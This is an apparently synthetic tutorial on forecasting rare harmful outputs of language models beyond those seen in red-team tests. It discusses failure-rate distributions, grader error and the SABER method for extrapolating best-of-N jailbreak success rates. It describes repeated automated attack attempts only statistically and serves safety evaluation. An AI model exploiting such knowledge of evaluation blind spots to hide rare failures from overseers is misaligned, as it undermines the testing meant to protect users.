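# Estimating rare AI failures beyond the worst observed case with fitted distributions

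## What is being estimated, and why the worst observed prompt is not enough

A red-team evaluation tests a language model with prompts meant to draw out behaviour the developer wants to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a poison. Evaluators judge the responses and count the failures. A test set usually holds hundreds or thousands of prompts, but a released model receives far more. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of its own research for general readers, contrasts thousands of test examples with billions of queries a day. Behaviour too rare to appear in the test may therefore appear in use. To forecast it, evaluators can measure how often the model fails on each test prompt, fit a probability distribution to these varying rates, and use it to estimate failure rates higher than the worst one they observed.

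Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 test prompts and expects 100,000 prompts of the same kind after release. On the worst test prompt, the model fails once in a hundred responses. The evaluator wants to know how often the model will fail on the worst of the 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces its method with a case of this size. The 1,000 prompts with measured failure rates are the fit set, of size m, and the 100,000 expected prompts are the deployment set, of size n. The extrapolation ratio is n/m, here 100.

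### Two sources of chance

At each step of a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce hundreds of refusals and then a harmful answer. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled responses to one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

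The prompts a model receives also vary by chance. Some requests almost never get past its training and a few do so easily, and nobody knows in advance how many of those few will arrive on a given day. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues involves both this variation and the randomness in the model's responses, because the quantity they forecast is a probability over those responses. Nazeri and colleagues describe earlier forecasting work, including this method, as concerned with the choice of prompt and not with the model's own randomness, which is a fair description of its emphasis.

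Published results can blur the two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card (the developer's public description) of Claude 2. Anthropic ran 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four cases in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a stock refusal. Four in 328 is the share of prompts that produced a harmful response. The share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful can't be calculated from the card, which gives no count of them. On one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful.

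Sampling each prompt only a few times hides most of this variation. If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, it has a 97% chance of passing all three of three samples and a 37% chance of passing all of 100. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 prompts on four models, first with three samples per prompt and then with up to 100. The share of prompts with no failures fell for every model. More samples do not always help, though. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) mentions unsafe outputs with a probability of one in a million, which ten samples per prompt will practically never reveal.

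### Failure rates, percentiles and survival functions

The failure rate of a prompt is the probability that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. It depends on the model, the temperature and the rule for judging responses, as well as the prompt. In Broadwater's data, the average failure rate of one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, rose from 5.4% to 19.5% when evasive answers without a clear refusal were counted as failures in addition to harmful content.

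Suppose that the evaluator has measured the failure rates of all 1,000 test prompts and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that they take only four values:

| Failure rate | Number of prompts | Share of prompts at or above this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 900 | all |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

A percentile marks a position in such a ranking. The 99th percentile is the failure rate that only the top 1% of prompts reach or exceed, which is 0.001 in the table. For rare events it is easier to count from the top, so the one-in-n level is the failure rate that only a fraction 1/n of prompts reach or exceed. The one-in-100 level is the 99th percentile, and the one-in-1,000 level, 0.01 in the table, is the 99.9th. For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the evaluator wants to know the one-in-100,000 level, or 99.999th percentile, which is not in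 the table.

Conversely, the survival function takes a failure rate and gives the share of prompts with a higher failure rate. Ten of the 1,000 prompts have failure rates above 0.0005, so the survival function at 0.0005 is 0.01.

### Three quantities that a forecast may target

"How bad will deployment be?" can mean several things, and Jones and colleagues define three of them.

One of the quantities Jones and colleagues forecast is the worst-query risk, the highest failure rate among the n deployment prompts. It matters most where someone who finds the worst prompt can send it repeatedly. Their forecast is the one-in-n level, the failure rate that a random prompt has a 1/n chance of reaching, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should lie near the one-in-100,000 level. It will seldom lie exactly there, even if the evaluator knows the distribution perfectly, because the highest of n random draws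 is itself random. The chance that all n prompts fall below the one-in-n level is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n, and the worst of 100,000 prompts has a nearly 10% chance of reaching the one-in-a-million level.

Another quantity is the behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold. This is the survival function at that threshold. It suits cases where a prompt counts as dangerous only if the model fails on it routinely. In their tests with two-option questions, Jones and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, above which the model prefers the misaligned answer. If the one-in-50,000 level is 0.5, then one prompt in 50,000 exceeds the threshold, and a deployment of 100,000 prompts should contain about two.

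The last is the chance of at least one failure when the model gives one response to each of the n prompts, the aggregate risk. With failure rates p₁ to pₙ, and responses independent of one another, it equals

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This is the relevant number when a single failure would be a catastrophe. It can never be lower than the highest failure rate, and it can be much higher. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.005% failure rate, the worst-query risk is also 0.005%, but the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%. Suppose the deployment set contains the four kinds of prompt in the table, in the same proportions. No prompt fails more than 1% of the time, yet the chance of at least one failure is about 94%. A test of the 1,000 prompts with one response to each would have found no failures 97 times in 100. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments on dangerous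 chemicals and pathogens, where the aggregate risk could be high even though no single prompt had a high failure rate.

When all the failure rates are small, the chance of at least one failure depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures, which is the number of responses times the average failure rate. Broadwater uses this product to convert test results into incidents per 100,000 queries, but notes that it is a first approximation because responses from a live service may not be independent. For the prompts in the table, the expected number is 2.9 failures per 100,000 queries. The worst prompt in each thousand accounts for about a third of these failures, so even an evaluator who cares only about the average needs to know about the rarest prompts.

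### What the test results show on their own

An evaluator can put an upper limit on the probability of failure without assuming any particular distribution. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit, which is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Kaur applies the exact version to AI test sets. When no harmful outputs are observed, the upper limit is 0.57% for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100.

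The quantity being limited depends on what the trials were. Repeated responses to a single prompt give a limit on that prompt's failure rate. Nazeri and colleagues are interested in this use, and their two-sided version of the formula gives a limit of about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. One response to each of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts gives a limit on the average failure rate across prompts. If the evaluator has measured the failure rate of each of 1,000 such prompts and found none above 0.1, the limit on the share of all prompts with failure rates above 0.1 is about 0.3%.

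These limits are sound but loose. A clean test of 1,000 prompts is compatible with an average failure rate of 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 responses, whereas the prompts in the table would produce about three. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant showed, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it can suggest that such effects are more frequent than they are. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark and concludes that clean results cannot certify safety at rates that low.

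The highest failure rate in the fit set is no better a guide to the deployment set. If all 101,000 prompts come from the same source, the worst is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is among the 1,000 in the fit set is 1 in 101. There is therefore about a 99% chance that the deployment set contains a prompt worse than any in the fit set, and the fit set results alone put no limit on how much worse. If one prompt in 20,000 has a failure rate of 0.5, for example, a fit set of 1,000 will contain no such prompt 95% of the time, while a deployment set of 100,000 will contain about five. The highest rate among 1,000 prompts is a 95% upper confidence limit only up to the rate that about one prompt in 330 exceeds. It has a 63% chance of reaching the rate that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, and a 1% chance of reaching the rate that one in 100,000 exceeds.

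### Extending the tail

To estimate failure rates beyond the worst observed prompt, the evaluator has to assume something about the shape of the distribution. The evaluator can estimate from the test prompts how failure rates rise from the one-in-10 level to the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels. A fitted distribution is then used to extrapolate that rise past the last data point, further into the region of rare, high values that statisticians call the upper tail.

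The lognormal distribution is a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors, as failure rates do. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. On a logarithmic scale, 0.0001 and 0.001 are as far apart as 0.001 and 0.01. The centre and spread of the bell curve determine every percentile, including those that no test prompt reached. If the spread is such that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 10, the one-in-100,000 level is about 15 times as high as the one-in-1,000 level. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 100, it is about 220 times as high.

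Estimates beyond the observed prompts depend on the assumed curve, and a sample of 1,000 prompts cannot show whether that curve still holds at one in 100,000. Most of those prompts are also harmless and far from the region of interest, so the Gumbel-tail method, the main method of Jones and colleagues, fits a line to only the highest failure rates.

### The same-distribution assumption

Every such forecast requires the test prompts and the deployment prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution. "The same distribution" means a test prompt and a deployment prompt are equally likely to be of any given kind. "Independent" means drawing one prompt does not make another more or less likely.

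Red-teaming prompts can be treated as draws from a distribution, even though they come from people or programs trying to make the model fail. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats the red team as a process that produces inputs. This process may have a small chance of producing a catastrophic input even if it has not done so yet. The forecast is then about what the same process would find if it ran for longer.

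Jones and colleagues ensured that the assumption held in their experiments. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each dangerous substance from one fixed instruction, then divided the prompts into fit sets and deployment sets. As they acknowledge, the experiments therefore test extrapolation to larger numbers of prompts but not to different kinds of prompts. They suggest that developers could draw test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, but attackers may adapt to the model after those prompts are collected.

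Independence can fail even within a single test set, because benchmark writers often write many prompts from one template. Kaur gives the standard correction, under which 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 526 independent ones if there are ten prompts per template and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1.

If the test and deployment distributions differ, the estimated failure rate can be wrong by almost any amount. Kaur gives the example of a model that fails only on a kind of prompt that almost never occurs in the test but makes up nearly all of deployment. The test will find no failures, and the deployed model will fail almost constantly. Real differences are easy to find. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However,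 those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with. Red teams introduce another difference when they keep prompts because the model failed on them, since the remaining prompts are no longer a random sample even of what the red team's own process produces.

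## Measuring unequal failure rates from repeated samples

A prompt's failure rate is a probability, so the evaluator has to estimate it, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens or by sampling many responses and counting the failures. Both methods produce errors. If the evaluator ignores these errors when fitting a distribution, they will look like real differences between prompts and distort the forecast.

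### Calculating a rate from one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a model's computation over a text. It gives the probability of every token, given the tokens before it. An evaluator can write a harmful response in advance, add it to the end of a prompt, run the model once and multiply the probabilities of the response's tokens to get the probability that the model would give exactly that response. This calculation has no sampling noise and works for very small probabilities. If a response consists of ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, the model will produce it about once in ten billion samples, far too rarely to measure by sampling.

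Jones and colleagues used such calculations for most of their experiments on dangerous substances because sampling would have taken much more compute. Each calculation gives the probability of one specific response and excludes all others with the same content, even the same sentence with its words reordered, so it is only a lower bound on the failure rate. The gap between this probability and the failure rate may also vary by prompt. For example, if a prompt leads the model to answer with a story, the model may often reveal the information but almost never produce the specific sentence.

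They also calculated the probability of a single informative word in the set response, given the prompt and the words before it. These probabilities are higher and take just as little computation. However, they apply to a model that has already begun to comply, so they are relevant only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's response.

Two-option questions don't have this gap, because the probability of the misaligned option is the failure rate. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect its behaviour on open-ended prompts.

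### Sampling responses and grading them

The share of failures among sampled responses is closer to what the evaluator wants to know, because it can include harmful responses in any wording. Measuring it doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it does require many responses. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, or a million in total. When fewer than ten prompts for a substance had produced any failures, they took 500 samples per prompt.

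Repeated samples are still needed at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the most probable token. Broadwater's additional samples at this setting revealed failures in many more risk categories. Such samples may be far from independent, though, which would make the usual margins of error too narrow.

Evaluators also need a way to decide which responses are failures. Jones and colleagues checked whether a response contained a particular keyword. This check can miss a harmful answer that uses a synonym, and it can flag a refusal that mentions the keyword. Most evaluators now use another language model as the grader, but it also makes mistakes.

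In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) compared their grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a human. One of them scored 200 responses without seeing the grader's labels and agreed with the grader on 80.0%. The human confirmed 73 of the 90 responses that the grader flagged as failures (81.1%), and the grader caught 73 of the 96 failures that the human found (76.0%). These percentages can't be used to correct the results of the full experiment, because the grader flagged 45% of the responses in this sample and at most 7.5% in the full runs.

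False alarms and misses affect a forecast differently. Suppose the grader wrongly flags a fraction a of acceptable responses and misses a fraction b of failures. A prompt with a true failure rate p will then have a measured rate of about

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

If b is 0.24 for every prompt, all the measured rates will be 24% too low. On a logarithmic scale, this error is small and leaves the spread unchanged. But if a is 0.001, a prompt with a true rate of one in 100,000 will have a measured rate of about one in 1,000, and more samples will not correct this. The problem is worse if the false alarms are concentrated on a few prompts, such as those on a topic the grader handles poorly, because these prompts will then appear among the worst in the fit set. The evaluator can catch this by reading some of the flagged responses to the highest-ranking prompts.

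### Why raw shares mislead a fit

Even with a perfect grader, the share of failures in 100 samples is a poor estimate of a low failure rate. The lowest share above zero that the evaluator can record is 1%. By the rule of three, a result of 0 in 100 is compatible with any rate up to about 3%. A prompt on which the model fails once in 100 responses can easily produce the same result as one on which it fails once in a million.

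Measured failure rates of zero also cause a practical problem, because fitting a lognormal distribution requires the logarithm of each rate, and zero has no logarithm. In their experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues could not fit their comparison method, which uses all the prompts, because too many prompts had failure rates too small to measure. They could still use the Gumbel-tail method, which needs only the ten highest rates.

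Evaluators may be tempted to drop the zeros or add a small constant to every share. Suppose ten prompts with 100 samples each produce 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 failures. The table gives the centre and spread of the logarithms under three treatments, with the centre converted back to a rate and the spread to a factor.

| Treatment of the zeros | Typical rate (geometric mean) | One standard deviation corresponds to a factor of |
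|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.4% | 2.7 |
| Add 0.001 to every share | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| Add 0.00001 to every share | 0.05% | 64 |

Every row uses the same data. A lognormal fit with these spreads would put the one-in-100,000 level at about 3, 8 or 130 times the one-in-1,000 level, so the forecast would depend mostly on a constant that the evaluator chose for convenience.

Random variation in the counts, known as binomial noise, distorts the spread too. Imagine 1,000 prompts that all have a failure rate of exactly 2%. With 100 samples each, about 130 of them would show no failures, and the worst would most likely show seven or eight. The measured rates would range from 0 to 7% or 8% although the prompts do not differ at all. In general, with s samples per prompt,

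variance of measured shares = variance of true rates + average of p(1 − p)/s.

The last term shrinks as s grows, but for prompts with low failure rates it can remain large compared with those rates. Dropping zeros tends to make the spread too narrow, while noise makes it too wide, and the two errors may not cancel.

### Five samples and 150 samples per prompt

Broadwater and Broadwater measured how much a small number of samples can miss. They ran all 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by risk category, on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They sampled five responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.2, then 150 new responses per prompt in a separate run.

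| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that failed, 5 samples per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of responses that failed, 150 samples per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed all 5 and failed at least once in 150 | 790 | 214 |

The share of failing responses hardly changed with more sampling because it estimates the average failure rate, and five samples from each of 5,694 prompts were plenty for that. An evaluator who only wanted the expected number of failures in deployment could have stopped there. But the number of prompts with at least one failure roughly doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma, so an evaluator who wanted to know how failures were distributed across prompts needed more samples.

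The counts also show how unequal the rates are. If every prompt had Qwen's average rate of 7.5%, five samples per prompt would have produced failures on about 1,840 prompts, and 150 samples on practically all 5,694. The actual counts were much lower because a minority of prompts produced most of the failures.

Some prompts failed less often than their first results suggested. Of the 84 Gemma prompts that failed in the first run, eight did not fail in the second. A single failure in five samples gives a measured rate of 20%, while 0 in 150 gives an upper 95% limit of about 2%. If an evaluator fits only the highest measured rates, such chance results can make up much of the data. Taking new samples for the highest-ranking prompts, and discarding the samples used to rank them, removes this bias from their measured rates.

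Grader error may explain part of the increase. If a grader wrongly flagged one response in 1,000, then 14% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 samples. Only 5% of Gemma's prompts did, so this grader must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of Gemma's responses, or its errors must have been concentrated on a few prompts. Its error rate on Qwen's responses could differ.

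### Fitting the counts instead of the shares

The evaluator can avoid both the zeros and the noise by fitting the distribution directly to the counts. This means assuming that the failure rates come from a distribution f(p) with unknown parameters. For each prompt, the evaluator works out how probable the observed count would be under that distribution. If a prompt produced x failures in s samples, this probability is

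P(x) = ∫ C(s, x) pˣ(1 − p)ˢ⁻ˣ f(p) dp,

where C(s, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the s samples are failures. The formula takes the probability of the count at each possible failure rate and averages over all rates from 0 to 1. Multiplying the results for all prompts gives the likelihood, and the evaluator chooses the parameters that make it as large as possible.

A count of zero is no longer a problem, because the evaluator doesn't have to pick a failure rate for it. Rates of one in a million and one in 1,000 can both produce a zero, and its probability is the average of (1 − p)ˢ over the fitted distribution. The model also accounts for noise, so if the counts vary only as much as binomial noise would make them vary, the best fit will be a distribution with almost no spread.

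Any distribution will do for f, including the lognormal, although the integral then requires numerical methods. The Beta distribution is popular because it gives an exact formula. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use it in a method they call SABER. The Beta distribution covers rates between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β:

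f(p) = pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β).

Here B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The average rate is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, and the smaller α is, the more prompts have rates close to zero.

The counts then follow what statisticians call a Beta-binomial distribution:

P(x) = C(s, x) B(x + α, s − x + β) / B(α, β).

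For m prompts with counts x₁ to xₘ, and leaving out terms that don't depend on α or β, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ℓ(α, β) = Σ log B(xᵢ + α, s − xᵢ + β) − m log B(α, β).

Standard software finds the α and β that maximise the likelihood. If some prompts have more samples than others, the evaluator replaces s with each prompt's own number of samples. Prompts with more samples then automatically carry more information.

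Feng and colleagues tested this fit on simulated data for 159 prompts with α = 0.4 and β = 4. Estimates from 50 samples per prompt were almost as precise as those from 1,000, because the remaining uncertainty came mostly from the limited number of prompts. In another simulation with 10,000 samples in total, they estimated α most precisely by taking about ten samples from each of 1,000 prompts.

That advice depends on the Beta distribution being correct, and it may not suit someone studying the worst prompts, whose individual rates matter more. Jones and colleagues suggest that evaluators could stop sampling prompts whose rates are unlikely to rank among the highest. Broadwater and Broadwater found that a prompt's text helps predict further failures. They used a model trained on other prompts' five-sample results to select, from the prompts that had passed all five samples, the 10% with the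 highest predicted risk of failure. This group contained 25.4% of the prompts on which Qwen later failed and 18.7% of those on which Gemma did. They note that failure rates among prompts selected this way do not represent the benchmark as a whole.

### From 100 attempts to 10,000

Feng and colleagues developed SABER for a different kind of forecast, in which an attacker makes many attempts at the same harmful request. In each attempt, an attack program randomly generates a version of the request, the model responds, and a grader judges the response. The success rate p therefore applies to the request rather than to one fixed prompt. ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts, is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

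A request with success rate p resists all N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that are still unbroken:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

For large N, the ratio in the second pair of brackets is close to N⁻ᵅ, which leads to the law

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N⁻ᵅ.

The unbroken share thus falls as a power of the number of attempts, and it falls faster when α is larger. (Feng and colleagues state the reverse at one point, but their formula does not support that.) Earlier experiments with repeated attempts had found such an approximate power law, and the Beta model offers an explanation for it.

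In practice they prefer a version that starts from the success rate already measured at s attempts and takes only α from the fit:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@s) · (s/N)ᵅ.

Suppose that 40% of requests have been broken after 100 attempts and that α is 0.3. The forecast for 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × (0.01)^0.3, or about 85%. With this α, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share, from 60% at 100 attempts to 30% at 1,000 and 15% at 10,000. The forecast is fairly sensitive to α. If the confidence interval for α ran from 0.2 to 0.4, the forecast would range from 76% to 90%. That range would not account for the possibility that the Beta distribution is wrong.

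### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public dataset. They tested all 12 combinations of three attack programs, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two graders. They ran 10,000 attempts per request in each combination to establish the true success rates. Then they drew 100 of these attempts at random, forecast ASR@1000 from them, and repeated the procedure five times.

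SABER was compared with a simple baseline that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate and calculates the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Under this baseline, a request with no successes in 100 attempts has a zero chance of success, no matter how many more attempts are made.

The average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 rows of the results table average to the figures above, which are also in the abstract, so the abstract is correct. The baseline's forecast was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations, as expected from a method that treats every observed zero as a true rate of zero.

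The average somewhat overstates SABER's accuracy, because in six of the 12 combinations attackers broke more than 97% of requests within 1,000 attempts, which leaves little room for error in percentage points. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, so SABER predicted that 17.5% of requests would remain unbroken when only 11.4% did. SABER's forecasts were too low in nine combinations and too high in two, and Feng and colleagues list this tendency to underestimate as a problem for future work. The choice of grader could matter more than any of these errors. For one attack on Llama, the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one grader and 88.0% with the other.

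The main test also covers only a tenfold increase in attempts, whereas the example above extrapolates by a factor of 100. Broadwater and Broadwater's results allow a rough check over a longer range, from five samples to 150. A Beta distribution that matches Qwen's average failure rate and its 771 failing prompts in the five-sample run (α ≈ 0.044, β ≈ 0.55) predicts about 1,460 failing prompts in 150 samples, compared with an actual 1,554. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts about 210, compared with an actual 290. Both forecasts were too low, as most of SABER's were, but this check uses two totals per model instead of the full counts, and the Gemma estimate is based on only 84 failing prompts.

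Feng and colleagues also tested whether the Beta distribution fitted their counts. It did in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three gave borderline results or had too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1, which suggests two separate groups of requests rather than one continuous range.

### The hardest requests and the worst prompts

We can infer little from SABER's accuracy about forecasts of the worst prompt in a larger deployment. After N attempts, the requests that remain unbroken are mostly those with success rates below about 1/N, so SABER's forecast of ASR@N depends on how many requests have rates very close to zero. Requests with success rates of 5% and 50% will almost certainly both be broken after 100 attempts. The difference between them therefore has practically no effect on ASR@N, but it is decisive for the worst-query risk.

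Two of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, both judged by the same grader, show how much the lower end of the distribution matters. One had fitted parameters of α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which imply an average success rate of 27% per attempt. The other had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which imply an average of 15%. But after 1,000 attempts, the first had broken 75% of requests and the second 93%. The first attack succeeded more often on easy requests but left more requests with success rates close to zero.

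Some requests may even have a success rate of exactly zero, for example because a filter always blocks them. No finite number of failed attempts can distinguish such a request from a merely difficult one. In the example with 40% success at 100 attempts, suppose that half of the unbroken requests are impossible to break. The success rate can then never exceed 70%, although the formula predicts 85% at 10,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests is unbreakable:

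ASR@N ≈ (1 − π)(1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N⁻ᵅ).

They did not use it for their main results. To fit it, the evaluator would have to estimate π from the zeros, which provide the least information.

SABER also forecasts the effect of more attempts per request, not of more requests. Its forecast applies to the 159 requests in the test, or to others drawn from the same distribution, and Feng and colleagues warn that α and β may change when the requests do. The example from the previous section, with 1,000 test prompts and 100,000 in deployment, requires extrapolating to new prompts at the upper end of the distribution. A fitted Beta distribution implies a failure rate that one prompt in 100,000 would exceed, but Feng and colleagues did not test any such forecast. An evaluator can still use their likelihood for this purpose by replacing the Beta distribution with one whose upper tail better describes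 the worst prompts.

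## Fitting a lognormal to all the failure rates

A lognormal distribution is easy to fit, but the mean and standard deviation that define it mostly describe ordinary prompts. Several other distributions describe ordinary prompts about as well but give very different failure rates for the worst prompt in 10,000.

### Why failure rates might be lognormal

The usual argument for a lognormal is that the quantity is a product of many factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal as long as a few of them don't dominate it, so the product is approximately lognormal. The University of Texas course notes *Lognormal Distribution* give the example of a pollutant's concentration after successive dilutions. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*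 (Mitzenmacher, 2003) surveys such processes across many fields. In the biological version, an organism grows or shrinks at each step by a random percentage that doesn't depend on its current size.

For language models, the argument applies most directly to rates calculated from one forward pass, which are products of token probabilities. But a short response has only ten or so tokens, and their probabilities are not independent. The first few may also largely determine the product, because a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. For rates measured by sampling, the factors could be features of the prompt. For example, a fictional setting might triple the failure rate and a request for exact quantities might halve it, whatever else the prompt contained. Many such effects together would produce a lognormal, but a real feature's effect may depend on the rest of the prompt.

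Even when the factors do multiply, the central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution better than its extremes. *Extreme deviations and applications* shows that, for a fixed number of factors, the far tail of a product depends on the tails of the factors, because the largest products occur when all the factors are large. The effect is strong for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose a prompt's failure rate is the product of seven independent factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation on the log scale puts the 99th percentile at 43%, when the true value is 10%, and the 99.9th at 324%, when the true value is 22%.

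A good fit also doesn't confirm that the factors multiply. *Log-normal distribution from a process that is not multiplicative but is additive* (2013) derives the same distribution from an additive process.

### From logarithms to a percentile

To fit a lognormal and read off a percentile, the evaluator takes five steps:

1. Take the base-10 logarithm of each prompt's failure rate.
2. Calculate the mean and the standard deviation, s, of these logarithms.
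3. Look up z, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen percentile of a normal distribution lies above its mean.
4. Calculate mean + z · s.
5. Raise 10 to that power to get back to a failure rate.

Suppose that 200 prompts have a median failure rate of 0.001, so the mean of the logarithms is −3, and that s is 0.8. One standard deviation then corresponds to a factor of 6.3, and about two thirds of the prompts have failure rates between 0.016% and 0.63%. The fit gives these percentiles:

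| Percentile | Share of prompts at or above it | z | mean + z · s | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 1 in 10 | 1.28 | −1.97 | 1.1% |
| 99th | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | −1.14 | 7.3% |
| 99.9th | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | −0.53 | 30% |
| 99.99th | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | −0.02 | 94% |
| 99.999th | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 0.41 | 258% |

The worst of the 200 prompts should have a failure rate of around 15%, so the last three rows are extrapolations. The last row is also impossible. The logarithm of a probability can't be higher than zero, but a normal distribution has no upper limit, and the fitted one gives about one prompt in 11,000 a failure rate above 100%. Capping the result at 100% wouldn't solve the problem, because nothing in the model slows the rise as the rate approaches 100%. The 94% in the row above is therefore suspect too.

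If the failure rates come from small samples, the evaluator should replace steps 1 and 2 with a fit to the counts, as described in the previous section.

An evaluator can also stop after step 2. *SHARP* (2026), a method for assessing social harms from language models, uses the mean and standard deviation of a risk score on a log scale. For the tail, it averages the scores of the worst 5% of the prompts tested. This avoids extrapolation but gives no estimate for prompts worse than those tested.

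The average failure rate under the fitted lognormal is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, here 0.8 × 2.303 = 1.84. This gives an average of 0.55%, over five times the median. About 31% of that average comes from the 1% of prompts with the highest failure rates, and a fit set of 200 prompts will contain only about two of those.

### The margin of error

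Another 200 prompts from the same source would give a slightly different mean and standard deviation, and so a different percentile. The variance of the estimated mean is s²/m, and the variance of the estimated standard deviation is about s²/2m. For normally distributed data, the two errors are independent. The percentile is the mean plus z standard deviations, so its standard error on the log scale is

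s · √(1/m + z²/2m).

At the 99.99th percentile, with s = 0.8 and m = 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.16 on the log scale. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 0.31, which is a factor of about 2. This interval runs from 46% to 194%, so nearly half of its width on the log scale is above 100%, which is impossible for a failure rate. With only 20 prompts, the factor is about 10.

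The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, that their failure rates are measured exactly and that the distribution is lognormal. It doesn't account for the distribution having some other shape, so the interval is least trustworthy in the far tail, where evaluators need it most. The interval widens slowly, from a factor of 1.6 at the 99th percentile to 2.4 at the one-in-a-million level. At the one-in-a-million level, the example gives a failure rate of 635% with an interval that starts at about 260%, so the interval looks reasonably precise even though every value in it is above 100% and therefore impossible.

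### Three models that agree on ordinary prompts

To keep the forecast below 100%, the evaluator can transform each failure rate p to a scale with no upper limit before fitting the normal distribution. One such transformation is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of failure. If the logit is normally distributed across prompts, the failure rates follow a logit-normal distribution. Another transformation is the elicitation score, −log(−log p), with natural logarithms. The score-normal model treats this score as normally distributed. A failure rate of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, 10% has a score of −0.83 and 90% has a score of 2.25.

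Jones and colleagues compare their main method with a baseline they call "log-normal", which is actually the score-normal model. They chose the name because −log p is lognormal under this model. The five steps above fit the plain lognormal, in which p itself is lognormal, so they give much higher forecasts than this baseline. Jones and colleagues fitted the baseline by calculating the mean and standard deviation of the observed scores. They then forecast the expected maximum of n draws, which is slightly higher than the one-in-n level. For 10,000 prompts, it is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.72.

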